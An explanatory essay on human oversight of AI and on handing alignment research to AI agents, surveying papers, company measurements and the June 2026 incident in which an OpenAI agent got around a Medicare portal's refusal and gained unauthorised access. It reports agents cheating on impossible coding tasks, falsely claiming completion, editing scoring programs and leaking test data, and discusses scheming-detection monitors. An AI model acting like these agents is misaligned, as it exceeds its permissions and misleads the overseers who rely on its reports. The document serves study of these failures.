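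The idea doesn't excuse every overseer. If the developer had plenty of time and approved the change without opening it, she deserves much of the blame. If her manager decided that she should review 20 changes a day, the manager made the mistake more likely. Elish's case studies show that blame can be misplaced, but not how often this happens.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. This includes understanding a system's limits, being aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and being able to override or stop it. The requirement's start was postponed in 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

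### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicine for an internal OpenAI test. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the website refused the agent certain information, and the agent found a way around the refusal. No engineer or clerk has become publicly associated with the failure, which makes it easier to see what the organisations did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the dates from emails and messages that the government later released to parliament.

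| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who was responsible for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gains access | OpenAI for the agent, Services Australia for the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email | Services Australia |
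| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness | Services Australia |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | The Australian government |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | The Australian government |

The harm was small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The delays are more troubling. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover what its agent had done and another four to tell anyone in Australia. It told ITPro that it had spent those four weeks "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese called the delay far too long and objected that OpenAI had sent the news to a public inbox. His government then took nine days to pass it from that inbox to his office.

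In Sheridan's terms, nobody was monitoring the agent closely enough to intervene. OpenAI found the incident only when it later reviewed what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. At one minute per run, a person would need about 1,900 years without a break to review a billion runs, so at this scale people have to rely on automatic monitoring, and somebody has to check that it works. Services Australia also missed the breach. According to Cyprus Mail, Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

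Managers and ministers are responsible for deciding how OpenAI monitors its agents, how soon it must warn an organisation that one of them has broken into, and who in Canberra should receive the warning. The engineer who started the run and whoever opened the inbox a day late are not to blame for those decisions. OpenAI has since apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The government has set up its own task force to review how it handles incidents that involve AI.

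## Should people hand research over to AI

Nobody has yet shown how to ensure that an AI system far more capable than people reliably does what its makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and some hope AI agents will do much of the work of solving it. Outsourcing alignment research is riskier than outsourcing most other work. If an analyst's agent writes a poor brief on school phones, a minister may adopt a poor policy and later reverse it, whereas poor alignment research by a company's agents may lead the company to release a dangerous system that it believes is safe.

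### Seven perpendicular lines

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, begins with a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this, and the client concludes that it must be possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that people who outsource alignment research would be in the client's position. His argument runs roughly as follows:

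1. To get good work from an expert, a client has to be able to specify what she needs and judge what she receives.
2. Nobody yet understands alignment well enough to do either for AI systems much smarter than people.
3. So the client's ignorance is the main limit on what people can gain by outsourcing alignment research to AI.

If he is right, a more capable or more honest AI helps less than one might expect. A well-meaning expert can still misunderstand a confused request or guess wrong about what the client wants, without either of them noticing.

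In an example from Wentworth, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model has only learned to predict text, so it produces whatever usually follows such a question. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds no deception, so his boss decides to trust the answer. But a model can be free of deception and still give an answer unrelated to whether the plan is good. Developers now train their assistants to answer questions, so this particular mistake is dated, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

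Choosing an expert to hand research to also takes expertise. When a company trains a model on human ratings, raters who cannot recognise good alignment research will reward work that merely looks good. Someone who hands over research and doesn't notice when it fails can't learn from the failure, so trying again won't help.

Better interfaces can prevent some mistakes. Wentworth recalls a story about pilots who kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. A small rubber wheel on the gear lever solved the problem. But whoever added the wheel had to know which mistake the pilots were making, and an interface for alignment research would likewise need a designer who understands alignment. His main advice is that people who hope to delegate alignment research to AI should study alignment themselves, because even partial knowledge should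 help them catch more errors.

### Is checking easier than doing?

A later review of Wentworth's post objects that the post neglects the main reason for hope, which is that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were generally false, someone who solved alignment could never convince anyone else. Commenters add that people outsource thinking at work all the time. The head of a company that makes phones or aircraft could not design one alone, yet the products work.

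Wentworth answered that most successful outsourcing of this kind has a special explanation. Often the client could have done the work herself, or at least each part of it. In other cases, she may be buying something so standard that other experts would notice if it were bad, as doctors can with each other's treatments. In some jobs, the real aim is only to impress people who are not experts. He gave the example of his uncle, who runs a septic-tank business and paid for a simple customer-tracking app that turned out to be slow and full of bugs.

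One commenter pointed out that the uncle could see the app was bad. But he couldn't recognise a good developer in advance, or afford to pay for one app after another until he found one. AI changes this because another attempt may cost very little, so he could reject nine bad apps and keep the tenth. This only helps with faults he can see, however, so whether people should hand research over to AI depends on the kind of work.

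A mathematical proof is the easiest case. If the client writes her theorem in a formal language and the AI writes the proof in the same language, a program can check every step. She doesn't have to find the proof or follow it, but someone must check that the formal statement means what she intended. An ordinary written proof is less safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists convincing but false proofs among the errors that current models make.

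The client can run a program and see whether it produces the right invoices. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and an agent may find a way to pass them without doing the job. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, cite a test by Anthropic in which its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks. In OpenAI's testing, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29 per cent of the time. Neither model could have completed these tasks honestly, so the rates for ordinary work are presumably much lower. Still, a client who knows nothing about programming would have trouble telling a real success from a false one.

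Wentworth's argument is strongest for a research agenda, a plan for which questions to study over the next five years. Nobody can test an agenda in advance, and by the time the results arrive, the money and time have been spent. Expert consensus can also be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. One commenter argued that if nobody can verify a solution to alignment, then nobody can trust a human researcher's solution either, so the problem isn't outsourcing. Wentworth replied that people can get better at verifying solutions as their understanding grows. This is a good reply as long as people keep learning while AI does more of the research, which the next two proposals are meant to ensure.

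### Extending a person's thinking

*Cyborgism* (2023) responded to an OpenAI plan in which language models would do much of the research and people would mostly oversee them. It proposes instead that researchers use AI to extend their own thinking. The post concerns base models, which are trained only to predict how a text continues. These models drift off topic, lose track of where a long document was going, and give very different results from one attempt to the next. Building an autonomous agent requires removing these faults, which the post warns would bring dangerous AI closer. But a person who supplies the direction can use the faults, because variable output sometimes includes a surprising idea and the model can offer a fresh view of a problem when the person is stuck in a habit of thought.

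The main example is Loom, a writing tool. A researcher writes an opening paragraph and Loom shows her several continuations. She keeps the promising ones, cuts the rest and asks for more from any point, so the text grows as a tree. There is no task to hand over, and by trying many branches she learns how the model tends to behave.

In this scheme only the person steers. Co-development is broader because the AI's contributions can also change the goal. The difference may be hard to maintain, since a researcher who picks one of five continuations is choosing among directions that the model supplied. *Cyborgism* acknowledges a significant risk of building systems in which the person is not really in charge, partly because nobody has precisely defined what being in charge means.

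It also describes three ways in which the project could fail:

- It may not speed up alignment research enough to matter. The evidence was mostly anecdotal, and Janus, who built Loom, reported that GPT-3 had been of little direct help with alignment, though very useful for understanding language models.
- It may make AI more capable of acting alone. One way to make a missile more accurate is to let it steer itself, and likewise the easiest way to make an AI tool more useful is often to give it more of the decisions. Records of how researchers steer a model would also be good data for automating the steering.
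- Other people may use the tools to build more powerful AI. The post considers this the weakest part of the plan. It suggests keeping some tools private, but expects that the more useful the tools are, the harder this will be.

Developers have since built the agents that the post warned against, so its techniques for base models matter less now. But its criterion that a good tool should increase a person's understanding and their fine control over the work still applies to agents.

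### Co-improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) want developers to train AI systems specifically to do research with people, so that each side improves the other's abilities and understanding over time. They contrast this co-improvement with self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and people stop taking part. By "co-superintelligence" they mean that people, too, would gain abilities beyond their present ones.

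This contrast leaves out a common arrangement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts systems by whether a person takes part in the improvement, only reviews a signal that the system generates automatically, or is absent. A company whose staff only review has kept people involved, but it isn't doing what Weston and Foerster propose. They want people and AI to share nearly every stage of research:

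| Activity | What people and AI would do together |
|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Identify where current systems fail and set the goals |
| Building benchmarks | Decide what a good solution must do, then build and refine tests for it |
| Inventing methods | Think up new algorithms, system designs and training data |
| Running experiments | Plan the tests, write the code and carry them out |
| Analysing errors | Study successes and failures and use them in the next round |
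| Safety and alignment | Develop safety methods, values and written principles for AI |
| Systems and applications | Design the computing systems and put results to practical use |
| Communicating results | Write up the work and check that it is clear and correct |
| Group research | Combine many people's views, organise debate and look for consensus |

The aim is better research rather than more papers, which Weston and Foerster see as the product of fully automated "AI scientists".

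The paper claims, for two reasons, that research collaboration between people and AI would bring faster progress than pursuing AI self-improvement. First, major advances in AI, such as the AlexNet image-recognition system and the large collection of labelled pictures used to train it, took people a great deal of effort and many dead ends, so anything that makes researchers better should bring the next advance sooner. Second, AI became much better at coding once developers concentrated on coding, and the same should happen with collaboration. The history shows that research is hard, and the coding example makes it plausible that developers can train AI to collaborate. Neither shows that a mixed team makes faster progress than autonomous agents with the same computing power. That would take a direct comparison, and the position paper contains no experiments.

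Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement is safer because people who take part at each step have more chances to notice and correct a wrong direction, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal. They also hope that AI with superhuman skill in theory could help people build provably safe systems. Extra chances to steer help only people who can tell that the work is going wrong, so Wentworth's first premise matters here too. Co-improvement answers him if the researchers learn as they go, as they are supposed to, but the paper gives no evidence on whether they do.

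Clark (2025), in *Import AI 437*, his newsletter on AI research, called co-improvement "a sensible goal which may be hard to achieve". Co-improvement differs less from self-improvement than the names suggest, since Weston and Foerster expect it to lead eventually to a superintelligence that can improve itself. They disagree with their opponents mainly about who should take part in developing it.

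### Why people may have to automate anyway

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that safety research will fall behind if people don't hand enough of it over to AI. AI systems can speed up capability research, and safe AI systems can also speed up safety research. The gap would grow if AI did the capability research while safety research still depended on a small number of slower human experts. For example, if agents made capability research ten times faster, safety researchers working at human speed would have one year to prepare for ten years' worth of progress.

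Developers could slow down instead. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important but doubts that they will manage a long worldwide pause. Without one, developers who share the work between people and AI are at a disadvantage against rivals who leave people out, because the steps that people still do limit the speed of the whole project, as they do in software delivery.

His immediate goal is what he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that it cannot be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the MVP first, and its help might let them succeed even if they could not do so alone. The logic seems sound, but it shows only that the MVP is no harder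 than a problem nobody has solved. People would also have to recognise that they had built one.

An MVP doesn't require what Carlsmith calls "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. People could let the agents carry on, evaluate the results as they arrive and step in when they find a problem. This is close to supervisory control, and it depends on whether people can evaluate the work. He expects that to vary between three kinds of research:

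- In some research, progress means improving a number, such as how well a model predicts text. This is the easiest kind to evaluate, and much work on making AI more capable is like this.
- Most experimental science requires more judgement, because researchers have to interpret results and decide what to test next. But new data can prove them wrong, and fields such as biology have a good record of reaching agreement.
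- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can evaluate a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. Their record here is much weaker.

Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. He would then use the automated researchers to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual part. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, ask physicists from other fields to derive those results with the AI's help, and see which methods of checking lead the physicists to the right answer. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see who finds them.

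People can also evaluate whoever produced the work. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still consider its authors' reputation and whether other physicists reviewed it. Researchers might train an AI on easy physics problems and then test it on harder ones they can still check. Success would be some evidence that it can also handle problems too hard for them to check. This weakens Wentworth's first premise, because a client who has good evidence about the expert doesn't need to judge every piece of work. An AI's work may still need closer checking than a colleague's, because researchers often have good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, and they may not have the same evidence about an AI.

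### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents does the research needed to show that the next is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new agent is to be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but worry that these agents could still produce an assessment that looks convincing and is badly wrong.

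An assessment depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how well a laboratory test predicts an AI's behaviour in the real world. This is hard to check because nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same weakness.

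Some invented numbers show how much a shared weakness can matter. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its new agent is scheming. It has ten papers, each reporting a test that a harmless agent always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the agent passes all ten, the probability of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is one chance in ten that all the tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming agent would pass every one. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then

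(0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.09,

which is about ninety times higher. A hundred more papers with the same assumption would still leave it at 9 per cent. Every paper could report its results correctly, and the company would still be far too confident.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more problems with AI research. Copies of one model share their training, and therefore many of their errors. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some mistakes may be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which could let the model being tested detect the test. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may have to rush. Eventually, some arguments may be too difficult for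 any human to follow.

In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. But a company that relies on a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith also warns that such a mistake may leave no second chance. He is more hopeful about using experiments to improve people's ability to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues reply that success on easier problems can't confirm success on harder ones if nobody can evaluate the harder ones. Splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones may help, but someone still has to combine the answers, and existing methods don't deal well with shared weaknesses.

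The paper makes a good case that many favourable results could mislead a company. It raises the possibility that reviewed AI research contains more hidden errors than reviewed human research, but doesn't show that it does. The errors it cites in current models were all caught, so they don't show how many go unnoticed. The paper proposes, among other tests, giving non-experts and agents a research problem that others have already solved but the agents haven't seen, and varying how the team divides and reviews the work. This could directly compare co-development with outsourcing.

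Co-development should help with some of these errors. A researcher who helped plan the ten tests is more likely than someone who reads only the final assessment to know that the tests share an assumption. Co-development helps less if she holds the assumption herself, or if the agent has learned to propose ideas that people like her find convincing.

### When AI outpaces its partners

Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement is faster and safer, but they also expect AI to overtake people "in more and more dimensions". Co-improvement is faster only while people contribute more than they slow the work down. After that, a company that keeps people involved gives up speed for safety. Weston and Foerster want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making, but by then people would be necessary only because somebody required it, and competitors would have a reason to drop the requirement.

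It may be too early to hand research over to AI. *Atria Dawn* (2026) argues that people remain hard to replace because they help decide which experiments are worth running and carry lessons from one project to the next. Tests in 2026 have begun to measure how much this direction adds. But the argument applies to today's AI. According to *Atria Dawn*, self-sustaining improvement would require AI that can consistently identify which improvements are worth pursuing, and such AI would need much less human direction.

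Safety may give people a reason to stay involved in research for longer, because they can often understand ideas they could never have produced. A researcher could keep learning from an AI that is much better at research than she is if it explains its work at a pace she can follow. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new results, chosen to convey as much as possible of what the agents have learned. Reviewers could then check those few carefully instead of skimming hundreds.

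In the later stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents propose the research directions and the measures of success, and people review the results, much as a funding body does with its grants. It would be harder for a researcher to keep shaping the goal. Like a funder, she could understand a project well but have little say in its purpose. If people want to keep doing research with AI at that stage, they will have to reserve some decisions for themselves before the agents become better at making them.

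Some arguments may be impossible for any person to follow, however much an AI explains them. Other AI systems could help check them, but Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new string theory research, even if AI divided up the task and debated the issues for them. Human experts might be equally unable to evaluate superhuman research. They would then have to rely on evidence about the AI that produced the research, or decide not to use the research.

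## What people still contribute to AI research

AI agents can already write the code for a research project, run its experiments and repeat published experiments. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. If people still improve AI research, as the case for co-improvement assumes, they must be contributing something else. Most of the recent evidence concerns three contributions: choosing problems, judging whether a result is worth anything, and noticing when a result is invalid. Not all of this evidence favours people; in one experiment, ideas from experienced researchers made no difference.

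### Building a benchmark with and without direction

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark has to be hard, because a test that every model passes can't separate them, and it has to measure something that matters. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested how well an AI agent can build a benchmark. One of them, Jason Weston, proposed co-improvement with Foerster, so they had some stake in finding that people matter.

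The agent used Muse Spark 1.1, one of Meta's own models, and went through ten rounds of the same procedure:

1. It decides what ability to test, collects sources and writes ten tasks, each with scoring criteria and a reference solution to show that the task is possible.
2. Two models attempt each task once. One is Muse Spark 1.1 itself and the other is Muse Glimmer, a weaker model.
3. Muse Spark 1.1 marks the answers. It also reviews the benchmark on five criteria, including whether the tasks are correct, feasible and useful.
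4. The agent starts its next revision from the hardest version that has passed the review so far, using the scores, the transcripts and the criticisms.

The review is there because an agent that only has to make models fail could write impossible tasks.

Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave an AI agent at the start. With no direction, the agent had only general rules and chose its own subject. With coarse direction, a person stated in one sentence what the benchmark should test. With detailed direction, a person wrote a full specification and picked the source material.

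The researchers tried coarse and detailed direction on two benchmarks. In Rebuttal Bench, a model has to decide whether a rebuttal really answers a reviewer's criticism of a paper. In Graveyard Bench, it has to propose a research idea that earlier work hasn't already shown to be a dead end. Two models from other companies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Nvidia's much smaller Nemotron, then attempted the best version of the benchmark from each run, with a lower score meaning a harder benchmark. The agent never saw their results.

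| Direction from a person | Benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's own choice | 98.0 | 80 |
| Coarse | Rebuttal Bench | 83.1 | 81 |
| Detailed | Rebuttal Bench | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| Coarse | Graveyard Bench | 90.7 | 75.4 |
| Detailed | Graveyard Bench | 84.4 | 52 |

Li and colleagues conclude that direction helps a lot when it is specific and only marginally when it is brief. This fits Nemotron's scores better than Claude Opus 5's, because about half of the total fall in Claude Opus 5's score on each benchmark came with the single sentence (14.9 of 32.1 points on Rebuttal Bench and 7.3 of 13.6 on Graveyard Bench). But each benchmark has only ten tasks, so one task is worth ten points, and some of these differences are smaller than that. Claude Opus 5 also still scored 84.4 on Graveyard Bench with detailed direction, a setting that looks hard judging by Nemotron's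 score.

A separate test looked at guidance during the run. In SilentTrain Bench, a model has to repair training code that runs without any error message but gives worse results than it should. The agent had detailed direction from the start, yet after five rounds Muse Spark 1.1 was still scoring above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run in two. One copy continued alone, and the other got three instructions from a person:

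- give the model a job that takes several hours
- build the tasks from complete source files instead of excerpts
- score the repair by testing how the code behaves

With this guidance, the best version brought Muse Spark 1.1 down to 64.2, against 88.1 without it. Nemotron scored 48.8 against 83.8.

This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because both copies had the same agent, subject and sources, though it is only one split of one run. It also shows that people can contribute more than the choice of problem. None of the three instructions changed what the benchmark was meant to measure. They came from a person who had looked at the failing attempts and knew how to build a better test.

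The comparison at the start of the run is weaker. All the results without direction come from a single run on a subject the agent picked, so the subject may explain part of the difference. Detailed direction always came with hand-picked sources, which may account for most of the difference. Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the tasks, attempted them, marked the answers and judged the quality, so a mistake it can't detect could pass through every stage.

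The largest gap is that no run tested equally detailed direction from another AI model. The experiment therefore shows that this agent does better with specific direction, but not that a person has to supply it. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

### When human ideas made no difference

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report a case in which agents did well without human ideas. They gave agents ten known alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The agents proposed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without greatly reducing its general ability.

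The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues found that giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve the results, and they suggest that such agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

The agents in the two studies had different jobs, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Meta's. Before Chen and colleagues began, other people had decided that deception and sycophancy were worth reducing and had built benchmarks to measure them, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again. The Meta agent had no reliable measure, because a low score could mean that its tasks were hard or that they were broken. Human ideas may therefore add little where researchers already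 have a score they trust, and more where somebody still has to create one. This is a guess, since the two studies also used different kinds of human help, but it is close to Carlsmith's view that research is easiest to automate when progress means improving a number.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no ready-made score. They gave the agents the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's own authors to grade the answer. The agents couldn't find the answer online, and the graders knew the problem better than most peer reviewers would. The test used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, and the agents were allowed six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

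The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. Two papers is a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. The main agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. But stronger models don't seem to have closed the gap in other professional work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that it had tested six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

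### Training agents to take direction

If agents do better with direction, it makes sense to train them to use it well. Most training relies on complete, fixed tasks with an automatic check. Real users leave things out, change their minds halfway and come back to say that a fix didn't work. Li and colleagues therefore developed AutoInteract, a method that trains a model on conversations with simulated users. They have tried it on programming, not yet on research. It works roughly like this:

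1. Take records of real programmers working with coding agents. An AI model summarises how each of them behaves, for example how vague they are and how often they push back or change a requirement.
2. Write general instructions for playing a user. Improve them by simulating what a real user would say next and comparing it with what that person actually said.
3. Create more user profiles by varying the real ones, but use only combinations of traits that occur among real users.
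4. Pick a programming task that has a known solution and a set of tests. The simulated user can see both, and has to steer the conversation towards the solution without giving it away.
5. Run the conversation, and keep it if it is realistic and has the right difficulty. The model that is about to be trained should pass at most 40 per cent of the time, and a stronger model at least 70 per cent. If the conversation fails these checks, revise it and try again, up to five times.
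6. Show the model the conversation up to the user's last message. It writes the final answer, and its reward depends on how many of the tests the code passes.

In one example, the simulated user first pointed to the faulty code, and the weaker model scored 67 per cent. A revision removed the hint but also a file that the models needed, and the stronger model scored only 67 per cent. The third version restored the file and revealed the requirements gradually. The weaker model then scored 25 per cent and the stronger one 100, so the conversation went into the training data.

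Li and colleagues trained two models. On programming problems that users explain over several messages, their training raised the share solved by the larger model, which has 27 billion parameters, from 37.2 to 50.6 per cent. Ordinary training on the same source problems raised it only to 38.0 per cent. On tasks rebuilt from real programming sessions, their training improved the model's score from 34.9 to 38.5 per cent, while ordinary training lowered it.

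But the trained models were not easier to work with. Li and colleagues also scored how much correcting the simulated user had to do in those rebuilt sessions. After training, this score rose from 2.91 to 3.44 for the larger model and from 3.78 to 6.58 for the smaller one. They present the 6.58 as a reduction, but only by comparison with the 6.73 that followed ordinary training. An agent that gets further with a task may give its user more to correct.

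Realistic simulated users mattered less than running tests. When Li and colleagues replaced the learned user models with one fixed prompt, the smaller model's average score fell from 34.0 to 32.0. When they used an AI judge instead of tests to assess solutions while building the training data, the score fell to 25.0.

The method is hard to apply to research, which usually has no set of tests to run. The simulated user also knows the right answer from the beginning, unlike a researcher. An agent trained this way may get better at following someone who already knows what the result should look like, which would make it easier to delegate to. But co-development needs an agent that can help when neither side knows the answer, and the reward depends only on the final code, not on what the person learns.

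### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Experiments with a few runs can't show how much research AI does inside the companies that build it. Anthropic has tried to measure this with its R&D Automation Index, a prototype that it published in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where no person does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the upper levels and most of the figures:

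| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below AL3 | Less than it does at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | About two-thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |

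In February, Claude had led less than 1 per cent of the work. The word "leads" suggests more independence than Claude has under the definition, because a person still sets the task and supervises. Like Bara's tiers, the levels do not indicate whether that person could judge the result.

Anthropic designed the measure, and its own models assigned the levels using the company's Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will bring in independent evaluators to monitor figures like these.

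OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, uses a different measure. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

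The same post reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and these are probably the ones where human judgement matters most. But an intervention doesn't prove that the agent needed help, since a researcher may step in because she has changed her mind about what she wants.

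Some human contributions at OpenAI are shrinking. Several teams have held office hours to help researchers with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance has declined at several of these, and one team has stopped holding them, because agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting.

An outside assessment followed in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, a figure it considers very uncertain. Most of this came from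 researchers who used AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

In informal polls, staff gave a much higher estimate, that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and making researchers faster, like making coding faster, doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

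Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

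Companies do not always exaggerate how much they have automated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Choosing, judging and noticing

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the company's agents write, but that share may understate their role in planning, because the most important decision in a project may take one line while the code that follows takes thousands. Li and colleagues call deciding which problems are worth making difficult "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate".

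People may want to keep choosing research problems even if AI agents become better at it. Ability matters more for judging results, where AI models have a specific weakness. Li and colleagues removed a section from good published papers, had two leading models write a replacement, and asked the same models which version was better. The models preferred the AI's version in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons. When the judge worked from a checklist that another model had written, it preferred the AI's version every time.

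Li and colleagues assumed that the published section was the better one, which may not always be true, but they could see why the checklists went wrong. The checklists gave credit for covering everything in the paper, so a section that crammed it all in scored well, and an expert who left things out on purpose lost marks. The researchers revised the checklists until the experts' sections ranked higher, then used them to train a model. In a blind comparison on their own papers, they preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. So developers can pass some human judgement on to a model, at least for writing, but here they needed good human work to set the standard.

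Invalid results are harder to spot because they often look like success. An agent that has to raise a score may add the test questions to its training data, or edit the scoring program so that it counts only the best of several runs. Li and colleagues collected 169 transcripts of research agents that contained cheating and asked eight AI models to find the exact commands involved. Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, it found 73 per cent of the cheating commands in a transcript, and 70 per cent of the commands it flagged were cheating.

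These figures may not match ordinary use. Li and colleagues used an AI model to insert the cheating in 128 of the transcripts, and in early trials agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Every transcript contained some cheating, so the test can't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent.

Li and colleagues also didn't test any people. People would have trouble too, because the median transcript is over a million characters long, about 15 hours of reading at 200 words a minute, and typically contains one cheating command. Companies don't attempt this kind of reading. Mint reports that Anthropic's automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of them.

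AI reviewers can also notice a lot on their own. In the benchmark experiment, Muse Spark 1.1 found a benchmark whose files revealed the answers and a source that the agent had cited but never downloaded. People are more likely to add knowledge of what a legitimate result looks like. Li and colleagues recount a case from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR saw agents stop training the moment they reached the target, or freeze parts of the model. These changes appeared to be improvements, but METR needed the contest's maintainer to tell which of them were real.

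## Experiments on mixed teams

The evidence on AI research comes mostly from a few runs or from one company's records. Psychologists and management researchers have tested mixed teams far more often, usually on smaller tasks such as classifying a picture or predicting a house price. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

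### Two yardsticks

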